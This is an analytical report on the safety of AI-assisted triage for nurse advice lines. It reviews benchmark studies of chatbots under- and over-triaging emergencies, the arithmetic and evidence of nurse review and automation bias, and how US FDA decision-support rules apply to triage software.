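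Chatbots missed a smaller share of psychiatric emergencies. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 vignettes, mostly in March 2026. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a margin of error from 1.8% to 15.9%. The rate was 8.1% when measured against the verdicts of a panel of clinicians. In the missed cases, the chatbots often recognised that the patient was deteriorating severely but justified a wait of a day or two on the grounds that the patient was not actively suicidal or violent. The asthma replies made much the same error, discounting one alarming sign because another was absent.

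Newer models still miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded comparison on questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50, and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50.

Replacing a model with its successor does not guarantee safer triage. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer versions in four model families. The newer version recognised a larger share of emergencies in two families, the same share in one and a smaller share in one.

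### "Today" instead of "now"

A test that accepts any reasonably urgent answer can hide missed emergencies. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on 200 synthetic fever cases, based on patterns in 1,200 visits to Nigerian health centres. For each case, the models had to choose between treating the patient at the centre, referring them that day and referring them immediately. Gabriel and Olawuyi both work for Iyawo Health, which runs a triage platform in such centres.

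The researchers' earlier scoring method counted any response to an emergency as safe unless it kept the patient at the centre, and all three models scored 100%. When the researchers required an immediate referral, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B still got all 100 emergencies right, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got only 23 right and marked the other 77 for same-day referral. The cases included blood pressure and oxygen levels, which a nurse on the phone usually does not have.

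The same weakness appears in a study with a more favourable result. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used 300 real messages sent to a medical website. The four leading set-ups, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, made no severe under-triage errors (two levels or more), but they recognised only 42% to 65% of the 26 emergencies. Since no miss was severe, the models must have assigned all the missed emergencies to clinical review within 24 to 48 hours.

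| Test | System | Emergencies one level too low | Two or more levels too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 | 0 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 chatbots | 23 of 415 | 0 |
| Gabriel and Olawuyi | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Gabriel and Olawuyi | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 of 100 | 0 |
| Zhou and Li | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 26 | 0 |
| Zhou and Li | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 26 | 0 |

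The pattern is not universal. In the test on breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 made one severe under-triage error among its 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash made three, and Grok 4.1 made five.

The harm from a one-level error depends on the scale. On most of the scales in the table, the level below an emergency allows a wait of one or two days. If a nurse line had levels for care within one, two and six hours, choosing the next level down would delay care much less, and the levels would better fit advice like "be seen within hours". Even same-day care can be too late when an illness progresses quickly. Sam Morrish died about ten hours after Devon Doctors received his non-urgent referral.

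### Over-triage and the effect of instructions

In several of these tests, over-triage was the more common error. ChatGPT Health gave 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home, and in 83 of them it recommended seeking care, usually at an ordinary appointment and never at an emergency department. In the psychiatric test, 763 of the 786 wrong answers were too urgent. The chatbots were least accurate for patients who needed an assessment within a week, choosing that level for only about a fifth of them.

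Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught every emergency in the Nigerian test, but it also referred 51 of the 60 "today" patients immediately. Gabriel and Olawuyi ranked the models using different penalties for each type of error. When the penalty for a missed emergency was extremely high, a dummy program that referred everyone immediately ranked above all three models. Llama 3.1 8B ranked first when the penalty for unnecessary referrals was very high, even though it had downgraded 77 emergencies. Half the test cases were emergencies, a much higher share than on a nurse line, so referring everyone would do worse in practice than it did in the test.

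Developers can shift the balance by changing the model's instructions, though not always in the direction they want. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models at 269 points in conversations built from real medical dialogues and patient questions. The conversations revealed the patient's story in up to three stages. Each model first received only the patient's words, and then also a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

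| Model | Urgent cases missed, without instruction | With instruction | Unnecessary care, without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 14.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | 23.5% | 61.8% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.9% | 19.6% | 64.2% | 59.3% |

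The instruction to "be safe" made GPT-5.5 more cautious and Claude Haiku 4.5 less cautious. The share of urgent cases missed fell in six of the 11 models and rose in five. These differences are small in absolute terms, because only 51 of the 269 points were urgent, and GPT-5.5 missed only three fewer with the instruction. Even so, a service that adds such an instruction needs to test its effect before trusting it.

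Hua and colleagues put same-day and emergency care in a single urgent category, so their test could not detect when a model recommended same-day care for a patient who needed emergency care. If a model recommended seeing a clinician when it should first have asked a question, they also counted that recommendation as unnecessary, which makes their over-triage figures look worse than those in other tests.

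A more specific instruction may work better. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone must see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant then scored 90.0% on the 60 vignettes, the best result in their study, although they ran this test only once. The two Claude models did slightly worse with extended reasoning, mainly because they over-triaged more of the patients without test results.

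### Questions the models do not ask

Asking for a missing fact was the hardest task in the test by Hua and colleagues. At 74 points, the patient had not said enough for anyone to choose a level of care. At these points, the models' main response was to ask for more information 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% of the time with it. More often, they recommended a non-urgent visit to a clinician.

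A model can also ask its questions too late in a reply, whereas a nurse would ask one question and wait for the answer. Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" It advised sitting down and drinking water, gave a long list of symptoms that would require an ambulance, listed common causes, and only then asked whether the room was spinning and whether the person had eaten. Spoken aloud, the reply would last about a minute, and a dizzy caller would have to remember the warning signs long enough to check them.

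In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) tested whether models can conduct a full interview. They built simulated patients from American emergency department records and let each of 11 models ask ten questions. Every model had uncovered 19% to 20% of the facts the patient could report after two questions, and 58% to 68% after ten. GLM-4.7-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, led with 68.0%, ahead of GPT-5.6 with 66.1% and Claude Fable 5 with 63.9%.

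Even the best interviewer missed about a third of the facts. Not all of these would have affected the urgency, since each patient's medication list alone contained about seven facts on average. In separately generated reference conversations, ten questions uncovered 66% of all facts but 86% of those that mattered for triage.

Models that collected facts well did not always judge them well. In a second experiment, the models read the same finished conversations and assigned each patient one of five urgency levels. GLM-4.7-Flash, the most thorough interviewer, under-triaged 62% of patients, more than any other model. Claude Fable 5 came closest to the recorded levels overall but still under-triaged 41%, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6.

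These figures don't estimate errors on a nurse line, because the reference standard was the triage level in the hospital's records, which partly reflects how many tests and treatments a patient is likely to need. Hospitals also assign these levels inconsistently. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million American emergency visits in which about a third of the levels met the study's definition of a triage error.

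Zhu and colleagues also looked at models' confidence, since a service could send low-confidence cases to a nurse. This only catches dangerous mistakes if a model is less confident when it makes them. They examined cases in which a model gave one of the two least urgent levels to a patient whom the hospital had placed in one of the two most urgent. Most models with enough of these errors to compare were about as confident in them as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made these errors, so confidence may be a more useful signal in stronger models.

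In the psychiatric test, chatbots rated their own confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 that missed an emergency.

A service could instead use two models and send a case to a nurse when they disagree. Zhou and Li tried this with five pairs of models. Agreement on self-care was fairly reliable, but when both models chose urgent review, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Two models can be prone to the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent observers.

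### Errors that arise on the phone

All of these tests gave the models text. On the phone, software has to turn speech into words or interpret the sound directly, and any mistake it makes can look like something the caller said. Suppose a daughter says that her father can't feel his left hand, and the software transcribes "can't" as "can". A 200-word transcript with only this mistake is 99.5% accurate but omits the most important symptom. Similarly, confusing "fifteen" tablets with "fifty" could change the disposition. A general accuracy score for speech recognition is therefore a poor measure of its safety for triage.

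If speech recognition makes more errors with some accents, callers with those accents will receive more wrong dispositions, even if the triage step treats identical words identically. An average over all callers could hide the difference. A useful test would run the same conversations as written text, machine transcripts and audio to see which errors the speech step adds. TriageSim, a simulation system described by Zhu and colleagues, allows this comparison.

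Translation can also introduce errors. An interpreter may summarise an answer and leave out a word such as "sometimes", while software that translates speech directly can make a recognition error and then a translation error. Iyawo Health's platform operates in English, Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, but the company's researchers tested models on structured entries such as age, temperature and symptoms, so their results do not show whether callers in all four languages would get the same disposition.

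A relative speaking for the patient can also change the information the software receives. In the psychiatric test, 24% of messages came from a relative or other observer, but each of these included every fact needed to choose the right level. Real relatives may not know all those facts. Changing the speaker can matter even in written cases. The physician who checked the rewritten cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues had eight replaced because the rewriting had changed their content or urgency, and one of the eight had simply made a relative the narrator.

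The opinions of relatives and friends can also change the level of care an AI system recommends. Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" to some vignettes and false alarms to others. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were both reasonable, the share of responses that changed level rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of all changes were toward less urgent care, though nearly all the answers that followed such a remark stayed within the acceptable range.

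The evidence on differences between patient groups is inconclusive. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients in the clear cases, but the data were compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher. In the ketoacidosis case with blood tests, it under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Results for men and women were similarly uncertain. The prompts stated the patient's race in words, whereas phone software would process speech, so even a firm finding of no difference would not rule out unequal treatment of callers with different accents.

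### Favourable results, and what vignettes leave out

Some tests have found no dangerous errors. In a 2026 study of gynaecological oncology, the AI did not downgrade any emergency in a set of 20 vignettes. But a small test can easily miss a serious problem. If a system misses a share m of emergencies, its chance of catching all n emergencies in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. Even if all 20 vignettes had been emergencies, a system that misses 14% of emergencies would have had about a 5% chance of catching them all. Zhou and Li's test, which found no severe errors in 26 emergencies, is just as compatible with a true rate of about 11%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 emergencies without a miss.

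According to Infermedica's own figures, 97.8% of recommendations from its engine, which Healthdirect's nurses use, are safe. The meaning of that percentage depends on the mix of cases and on what counts as safe. If 20 of 1,000 callers had an emergency, a program that missed all 20 and gave unsafe advice to two other callers would also be 97.8% safe.

Real patients can provide a harder test than invented ones. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, an older study, used the cases of 37 people who had come to an emergency department and compared each system's advice with the views of three doctors. Ada's symptom checker gave unsafe advice for 14% of patients, WebMD's for 19%, ChatGPT 4.0 for 22% and ChatGPT 3.5 for 41%. Developers have long since replaced both ChatGPT models. The patients were also very different from typical nurse line callers, because they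 had all already decided to go to hospital.

None of these percentages is comparable with the 3.7% of ordinary calls that Danish nurses under-triaged, because most are percentages of emergencies or of deliberately difficult cases. Vignettes also give the model only one chance to answer, so they can't show whether the caller would have understood the advice, mentioned another symptom or phoned back if the illness got worse.

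Models also appear more accurate when they are tested on complete vignettes. With the short instruction, the 11 models tested by Hua and colleagues averaged 73.9% accuracy once the patient had disclosed everything, but 58.4% across all stages of the same conversations. They gave the right response at every stage in only 34.9% of cases. A caller who is told at the first stage to make an appointment may hang up before disclosing everything.

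More problems appear when real people use the models. In controlled studies cited by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice. Healthcare Brew reports a British study, with a different design, in which general-purpose models gave users the wrong triage advice most of the time.

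## What the nurse's review catches and misses

Vignette tests score the software's recommendation, but callers to a nurse line receive the nurse's decision, which may differ. Nurses can raise a recommendation that is dangerously low, so their review should make triage safer than the software alone. They can also mistakenly lower a correct urgent recommendation, creating an under-triage that the software had avoided.

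### The arithmetic of review

Among callers who need urgent care, let u be the share whom the software under-triages. Let c be the share of those errors that the nurse corrects, and d the share of the software's correct urgent recommendations that the nurse wrongly lowers. After review, the under-triage rate among urgent callers is

u(1 − c) + (1 − u)d.

The part before the plus sign is the errors the nurse lets through, and the part after it is the errors she adds.

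In a hypothetical example with 10,000 urgent callers, the software under-triages 500 (u = 5%). The nurses correct 300 of these errors (c = 60%) and miss 200. They also wrongly lower 285 of the other 9,500 recommendations (d = 3%). After review, 485 callers (4.85%) are under-triaged, 15 fewer than with the software alone.

| Situation | u | c | d | Under-triage after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
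| Starting values | 5% | 60% | 3% | 4.85% |
| Nurses catch more errors | 5% | 90% | 3% | 3.35% |
| Nurses wrongly lower fewer calls | 5% | 60% | 1% | 2.95% |
| Both improvements | 5% | 90% | 1% | 1.45% |
| Better software, same nurses | 2% | 60% | 3% | 3.74% |
| Worse software, same nurses | 20% | 60% | 3% | 10.4% |

Lowering d by one percentage point spares 95 of the 10,000 callers, while raising c by one point spares five. The gap is this large because the software gets most urgent calls right, so the nurse has far more chances to overturn a correct recommendation than to fix a wrong one.

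Review reduces under-triage only when uc is greater than (1 − u)d. With the starting values, d has to stay below about 3.2%. If better software brings u down to 2%, d has to stay below about 1.2%. Nurses who kept their old habits would then nearly double the software's under-triage rate, from 2% to 3.74%, so a readiness to lower recommendations that did little damage with the earlier software can become dangerous.

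The formula leaves out callers who don't need urgent care, and sparing them an unnecessary night in hospital is one of the main reasons for review. It also counts every error equally. Nurses may catch the most alarming mistakes and wrongly downgrade only borderline cases, in which case the 485 remaining errors would do less harm than the original 500. The English clinicians cut false alarms but missed more of the patients who were later admitted, which is the kind of trade-off a high d produces.

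The value of c also varies with the kind of error. Many wrong recommendations begin with a wrong or missing answer, and on most lines the nurse enters the answers. The nurse who recorded "no" to blood in Sam Morrish's vomit was also the only person reviewing the recommendation that followed, and she was badly placed to notice her own mistake.

### What 83% agreement leaves open

Healthdirect in Australia has published the largest study of nurses working with a probabilistic engine. McMahon, Gellert and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,552,592 encounters between April 2023 and March 2025. Nurses agreed with 83.3% of the software's recommendations and raised the urgency of most of the rest, according to The Medical Republic's *AI triage works, sending people to the right care, Healthdirect finds*.

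This agreement rate is compatible with almost any value of c. Two hypothetical services each take 10,000 calls, of which 1,000 are urgent. In each, the software under-triages 50 of the urgent callers, and nurses accept 8,330 recommendations, raise 1,200 and lower 470, so both services report 83.3% agreement. In one service, the raised calls include all 50 under-triaged ones, so c is 100%. In the other, nurses accept all 50 errors and raise 1,200 calls that didn't need it, so c is zero. In either service, the nurses could have been right to lower all 470 calls or wrong about many of them.

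Agreement between the nurse and the software would mean more if they had judged each call separately. At Healthdirect, according to Luckraj and colleagues, the software produces an initial disposition and the nurse then applies her judgment to it, so a nurse who accepted every disposition would agree with the software 100% of the time.

The researchers suggest that nurses raised the urgency of calls because they noticed things the software could not detect, such as a caller's distress. They also accept that the software may have been wrong, which they say needs investigation because they had configured it to lean toward over-triage. If a program already errs on the side of caution and nurses still often raise the urgency, either the nurses are even more cautious or the program is missing something.

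Infermedica's *Driving virtual care adoption on a national scale with AI-powered virtual triage* reports where callers intended to go for care. The share who planned to go to an emergency department in person fell from 36.7% before triage to 24.6% after it, and the share unsure where to go fell from 43.2% to 0.2%. These figures do not show where callers went or whether they were safe there. The drop in planned emergency visits is good if those callers had minor illnesses, but it would also occur if nurses were wrongly lowering urgent recommendations.

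The study was also not independent. Its nine authors, listed in Healthdirect's *Research publications*, include the service's chief executive, Bettina McMahon, and its chief insights officer, Mitchell Burger, along with Maria Marecka of Infermedica, which supplies the software. Healthdirect Australia has separately arranged for an institute at Macquarie University to assess the system's accuracy, safety and effectiveness.

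Healthdirect has been training its nurses to direct callers to other services. It reports in *We're investing in training for our nurses* that nurses are more confident recommending alternatives and that there are fewer avoidable emergency department visits. The training may well reduce over-triage, but it could also raise d, and agreement rates and callers' intentions would not reveal the increase.

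### Two audits of Healthdirect's overrides

To find c and d, someone has to judge the software's and the nurse's dispositions separately on the same call. Researchers at the University of Melbourne did this twice for Healthdirect, when it used the software that preceded Infermedica's. Clinicians listened to recordings of calls about abdominal pain, limb pain and vomiting in toddlers.

*Audit of the healthdirect nurse triage service “Attend an Emergency Department immediately” outcome* (McKenzie and Dalach, 2021) examined 75 calls in which the software had recommended seeing a doctor within 2 to 12 hours and the nurse had recommended an emergency department instead. The assessors judged that the software had under-triaged 35 of the 75 calls and that the nurse had made the right recommendation in 32 of those 35. The follow-up, *Audit of the healthdirect nurse triage service outcome* (McKenzie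 and Shagar, 2023), found that the software had under-triaged 26 of another 75 such calls. The nurses had corrected all 26, but they had over-triaged 32 of the 75.

Nurses catch real errors, some in large numbers. But the catch rate of 26 out of 26 doesn't show how often they catch under-triage, because the researchers selected only calls in which the nurse had overridden the recommendation. This left out under-triaged calls in which the nurse accepted it.

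Some of those calls were in another group of 75, in which the nurse's final advice was a doctor's appointment but the caller chose to go to the emergency department. The software had under-triaged 13 of these callers, and 11 were still under-triaged after the nurse's review. The callers' decision to go to hospital made up for most of the errors.

Together, the two groups give a crude estimate of c. In the full set of 44,412 calls from which McKenzie and Shagar drew their sample, nurses raised 694 to an emergency department, and callers raised another 4,754. Applying the error rates in the two samples to these totals gives about 1,065 under-triaged recommendations, of which nurses corrected about 370, or 35%. The samples were small, their mix of complaints differed from the full set, and the assessors initially agreed only modestly, so the true figure could easily be 20% or 50%.

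The estimate also leaves out callers who accepted advice to see a doctor within hours. Among calls where the software, nurse and caller all agreed on this advice, the assessors found four cases of under-triage in 69 calls in 2021 and none in 25 calls in 2023. An agreement rate would count those four errors as successes, and including more like them would lower the estimate of c further.

Nobody measured d, and neither audit included a group of calls in which the nurse had lowered an emergency department recommendation, although review is most likely to have created a danger in those calls. Totals in McKenzie and Shagar's audit imply that nurses lowered between 812 and 937 of the software's 26,359 emergency department recommendations, or just over 3%. McKenzie and Shagar report only 118, but that appears to be the net change after adding the calls that nurses raised to the emergency department.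 Many of the lowered recommendations were probably right, since the software over-triaged heavily, but the audit's conclusion that the service is "very safe" rests on a sample that left them out.

In vignette tests before its adoption, the current software, Infermedica's engine, under-triaged 9 of 47 cases in one round and 7 of 41 in the next. These included 3 of 13 emergencies in the first round and 1 of 13 in the second. Luckraj and colleagues concluded that the engine was at least as safe as the old system, which had under-triaged 7 of 47 cases. They noted that nurses apply their own judgment, and quoted the 2021 audit's finding that nurses had corrected under-triage. The audit shows that nurses can correct under-triage, but it doesn't show how many errors they miss.

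The audits also show why overrides are hard to interpret. In 28 of the 75 calls that nurses raised in 2023, the assessors noted that no suitable less urgent service was available. A nurse who sends a caller to hospital because the local surgery is closed has overridden the software without disagreeing with its medical assessment.

### Why nurses accept wrong recommendations

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A nurse may follow a wrong recommendation, or may overlook a danger because the software's questions didn't cover it.

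Together, the two Australian audits come close to a natural experiment. In the 2021 calls, the software recommended the emergency department for 28.7% of callers and nurses for 33.9%. In the 2022 and 2023 calls, those shares rose to 59.4% and 58.8% respectively. Among sampled calls where software, nurse and caller agreed on the emergency department, assessors found over-triage in none of 73 calls in the earlier audit and 7 of 25 in the later one. Other changes may have contributed, since more of the later calls were about abdominal pain and nurses may have had fewer appointments to offer. But if nurses had been judging urgency independently, such a large rise in the software's emergency department recommendations should have produced many more overrides.

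In one call from the later audit, a person with advanced cancer was in increasing pain. The nurse used the abdominal pain protocol, which did not seem to allow for cancer pain, and asked every question in it, including whether the caller had been scuba diving lately. The assessors noted that she did not acknowledge the pain and used very little clinical judgment. The software and the nurse both recommended seeing a doctor within hours, and the caller eventually went to an emergency department.

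Experiments on doctors show the same tendency. In *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2014), 26 British family doctors chose prescriptions for written cases, then saw computer advice that was sometimes wrong and chose again. After seeing the advice, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%. The advice improved their answers overall, but new mistakes offset about two-fifths of the corrections.

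Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a rating that supposedly came from AI. When the rating was correct, very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of scans. When it was wrong, they did so for 46%, compared with 20% for inexperienced radiologists. Radiologists can look at a scan for as long as they want, whereas a nurse has to judge a caller's breathing as it happens.

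Nurses also get little practice at catching errors. If one call in ten is urgent and the software under-triages 5% of those, a nurse who takes 40 calls a shift will meet one such error in every 200 calls, or about one a week. If the software under-triaged only 1% of urgent calls, she would meet one every five weeks, and almost every recommendation she accepted in between would turn out fine, as far as she knew. Under those conditions, c is unlikely to stay at 60%. A service that upgrades its software and assumes its nurses will keep catching the same share of errors is probably optimistic.

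Time pressure also encourages nurses to accept the software's recommendation. A nurse often has to listen, type, search the patient's record and operate the software at the same time, and one who doubts the recommendation has to ask more questions while other callers wait. Hurried review may be one reason the shortest English calls had more potential under-triage by one measure.

### Alerts and suggested questions

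Software can also try to correct the person taking the call by interrupting with a warning or suggesting what to ask. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known trial of such a warning. It took place at Copenhagen's emergency number and involved dispatchers rather than advice-line nurses. A program listened to the calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert for a random selection of these calls.

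Of the 654 flagged patients who were in cardiac arrest, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet across all calls, the program alone identified a larger share of arrests than unaided dispatchers did. Patients largely did not benefit from this extra sensitivity because a dispatcher had to believe the alert first.

In the trial, only about one alert in eight concerned a real cardiac arrest. People who see many false alarms start to dismiss every alert, which is known as alert fatigue. The habit is hard to break because dismissing an alert is usually correct when seven in eight are false. The speech software tested is now several generations old, so a current system might produce fewer false alarms, but when an emergency is rare, it will always be difficult to make most alerts true.

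The Norwegian study *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* tested a program that suggested questions, organised the nurse's notes and marked dangerous combinations of symptoms in red, but left the disposition to the nurse. Twenty-two nurses took calls from actors with 15 scripted illnesses, first without the program and then, five months later, with it. A rater who did not know which round each recording came from scored 320 pairs of calls.

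Overall medical quality rose slightly, from 6.83 to 7.16 out of 10. The share of calls with the best disposition rose from 69% to 75%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the patient safety score hardly changed. Nurses under-triaged 49 calls without the program. When using it, they no longer under-triaged 32 of those calls, but they under-triaged 13 others. Some of this is the variation expected when any nurse takes the same call twice.

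The small gain probably overstates how much the program helped. The researchers had trained the program on the 15 test cases, and they had no comparison group. The nurses had also heard every case once already and had five more months of experience.

With the program, nurses collected less information about where the patient was and did less to make sure that callers understood the advice and could follow it. The address may be the most important fact in the record if a patient collapses before the call ends, but the program had no questions about location and no field for it. The researchers think the program's prompts may have drawn nurses' attention away from topics the prompts didn't cover.

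### Designs for review

A service can change c and d by changing when the nurse sees the recommendation, what she must do to override it, and which calls she reviews.

The nurse can record her own disposition before the software displays one. The service could then act on the more urgent of the two, or have the nurse look again whenever they differ. Suppose the software would under-triage 5% of urgent callers and the nurse on her own 6%. If their errors were unrelated and the service always acted on the more urgent disposition, only 0.3% of urgent callers would be under-triaged.

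However, the software's and the nurse's errors are related because both opinions come from the same conversation. If 2% of urgent callers never reveal the decisive symptom, both will miss it, so the under-triage rate cannot fall below 2%. Acting on the more urgent opinion also increases over-triage. If the software over-triages 20% of non-urgent callers and the nurse 9%, and these errors are independent, the combined rate would be about 27%.

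Letting the nurse reconsider avoids some of this over-triage but reintroduces automation bias. The British family doctors also wrote down an answer before they saw the computer's advice, and they still changed some correct answers to wrong ones. The original answer does stay on file, however, so a supervisor can find the calls in which a nurse changed a correct disposition after seeing the computer's advice.

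A triage service can require nurses to give a reason whenever they lower the software's recommendation, while letting them accept or raise it freely. This adds work only to the decision that can create under-triage. If the rule reduced d from 3% to 1% in the starting example, which is an assumption and not a measured effect, final under-triage would drop from 4.85% to 2.95%. Nurses in a hurry might type the same stock phrase each time, but a useful reason would state a fact the software lacked, such as that a specialist had examined the patient that morning. The rule will also leave more over-triage uncorrected, because some nurses will find it easier to send a caller to hospital than to explain why they haven't.

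Having the software explain its advice is less promising. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians written cases with predictions from a deliberately biased model. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model should have exposed the bias, but it did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

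When reviewers see only some calls, the choice of calls determines which errors they can fix. At the Mayo Clinic's nurse line in the American Midwest, nurses can phone an emergency doctor for a second opinion on a protocol's recommendation. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15,196 of these consultations. The doctors agreed with the protocol in 56%, lowered the urgency in 34% and raised it in 10%.

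Of the 5,164 patients whose urgency the doctors lowered, 1,656 still came to one of the health system's emergency departments within 72 hours. Hospitals admitted, observed or transferred about 131 of them. That is 2.5% of all the patients whose urgency was lowered, compared with about 7% of those for whom the doctor had agreed with the protocol, so the doctors mostly lowered the urgency of the right patients. But about 830 patients across the study needed that kind of hospital care, and a doctor had lowered the urgency for roughly one in six of them.

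Some of those 131 became ill after the call, and others may not have been harmed by being seen a day later. The study did not measure deaths, intensive care or missed diagnoses, and patients who went to another health system would not appear in its records. The study therefore cannot show that the lowering was safe.

The service encouraged nurses to consult a doctor when the protocol recommended immediate care, and these cases made up 73% of consultations. This fits the aim of reducing emergency department visits, but it gives doctors many chances to downgrade a correct recommendation and few to help a patient wrongly advised to stay at home. Doctors were also unavailable between 1 a.m. and 7 a.m., roughly the hours when English and Danish researchers found more under-triage.

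A service mainly worried about missed emergencies could do the reverse, having nurses review only the less urgent recommendations and allowing them only to raise the urgency. Then d would be zero, and with the starting values final under-triage would be 2%. Nurses would correct none of the software's over-triage and would spend most of their time on callers who didn't need more urgent care, so this design is practical only if the software doesn't over-triage heavily.

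When a nurse reviews only selected cases, she also cannot correct errors in the rest. Sweden's 1177-direct, an online symptom checker, gives some patients self-care advice automatically, tells others to go to an emergency department and passes the rest to a nurse by chat. If only half of a service's under-triage reaches a nurse and she corrects 60% of what she sees, the service corrects 30% of its under-triage (c = 30%).

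Nurses who work with that system are not inclined to trust it blindly. Hermansson-Borrebaeck, Milos-Nymberg and colleagues surveyed 164 of them for *Factors affecting nurses’ acceptance of a digital triage platform* (2026). About 62% had little intention of using or recommending the system, and 51% rated its effect on their work environment negatively, even though its advice had been safe 94% of the time in an earlier test on written cases. The survey did not measure errors. This distrust may protect patients from automation bias, but a nurse who doubts every recommendation is also more likely to lower the urgency of a correct one.

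## When the law treats triage software as decision support

In the United States, triage software that advises a nurse may not legally count as a medical device if the nurse can check the reasons for its advice. European law usually regulates the same software with or without a nurse, and Australian law has its own exemption for tools that advise clinicians.

Three fictional products help to show when the law treats triage software as decision support. The man who has been vomiting since breakfast, and has had constant belly pain since noon, phones three services.

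- The first service uses a protocol program. The nurse reads the questions from her screen, ticks the one about constant pain and sees "emergency department now".
- The second uses an AI interviewer. A voice agent questions the man for several minutes, then gives the nurse a summary and the same recommended disposition.
- The third uses an autonomous tool. It questions the man and tells him to go to an emergency department, and no clinician decides his case.

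### Four conditions in American law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, and the maker often needs the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. Congress excluded some decision support from these rules. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, the agency explains how it interprets the exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions come from the statute, and software has to meet all of them:

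1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from systems that measure the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
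4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

Nurse-line software usually meets the first condition because it works from the caller's words. FDA counts symptoms, age and a single blood pressure reading as medical information, but treats the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It also lists software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough as a device. An AI interviewer that only transcribed the vomiting man's answers would probably pass, but one that assessed his breathlessness by sound, as nurses routinely do, would fail and lose the exemption.

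The second condition may be harder for a language model to meet. FDA expects general medical information to come from independently verified sources, such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. Unlike a program that applies a published protocol, a model that chooses a disposition from patterns in its training data may not be able to cite such a source.

For the third condition, FDA defines a health care professional as someone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to give care. Registered nurses and licensed practical nurses both qualify. An English-style call handler, who has no clinical qualification, probably would not. A program like NHS Pathways could therefore be exempt when a nurse uses it but count as a device when a call handler does, even if both see the same screen.

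### One disposition or a list

Triage software normally recommends a single disposition, which used to be a serious obstacle under the third condition. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (FDA Law Blog, 2026) recounts that FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Under a policy known as enforcement discretion, FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. FDA Law Blog stresses that the software still fails the third condition. FDA could therefore reverse its policy without a new law.

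The law firm Covington notes that FDA has not defined when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". Under the fictional vomiting protocol, the man with constant pain has only one suitable disposition. The 80-year-old woman with diabetes, whose symptoms all fell just short of the protocol's thresholds, is a harder case. One nurse might send her to hospital and another might want a doctor to see her within four hours. If a program showed only one of these dispositions, its maker could not easily claim that the other was inappropriate. Showing a ranked list of both would make the nurse choose between them, and would fit the third condition better because FDA accepts prioritised lists of options.

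### Whether the nurse has time to check

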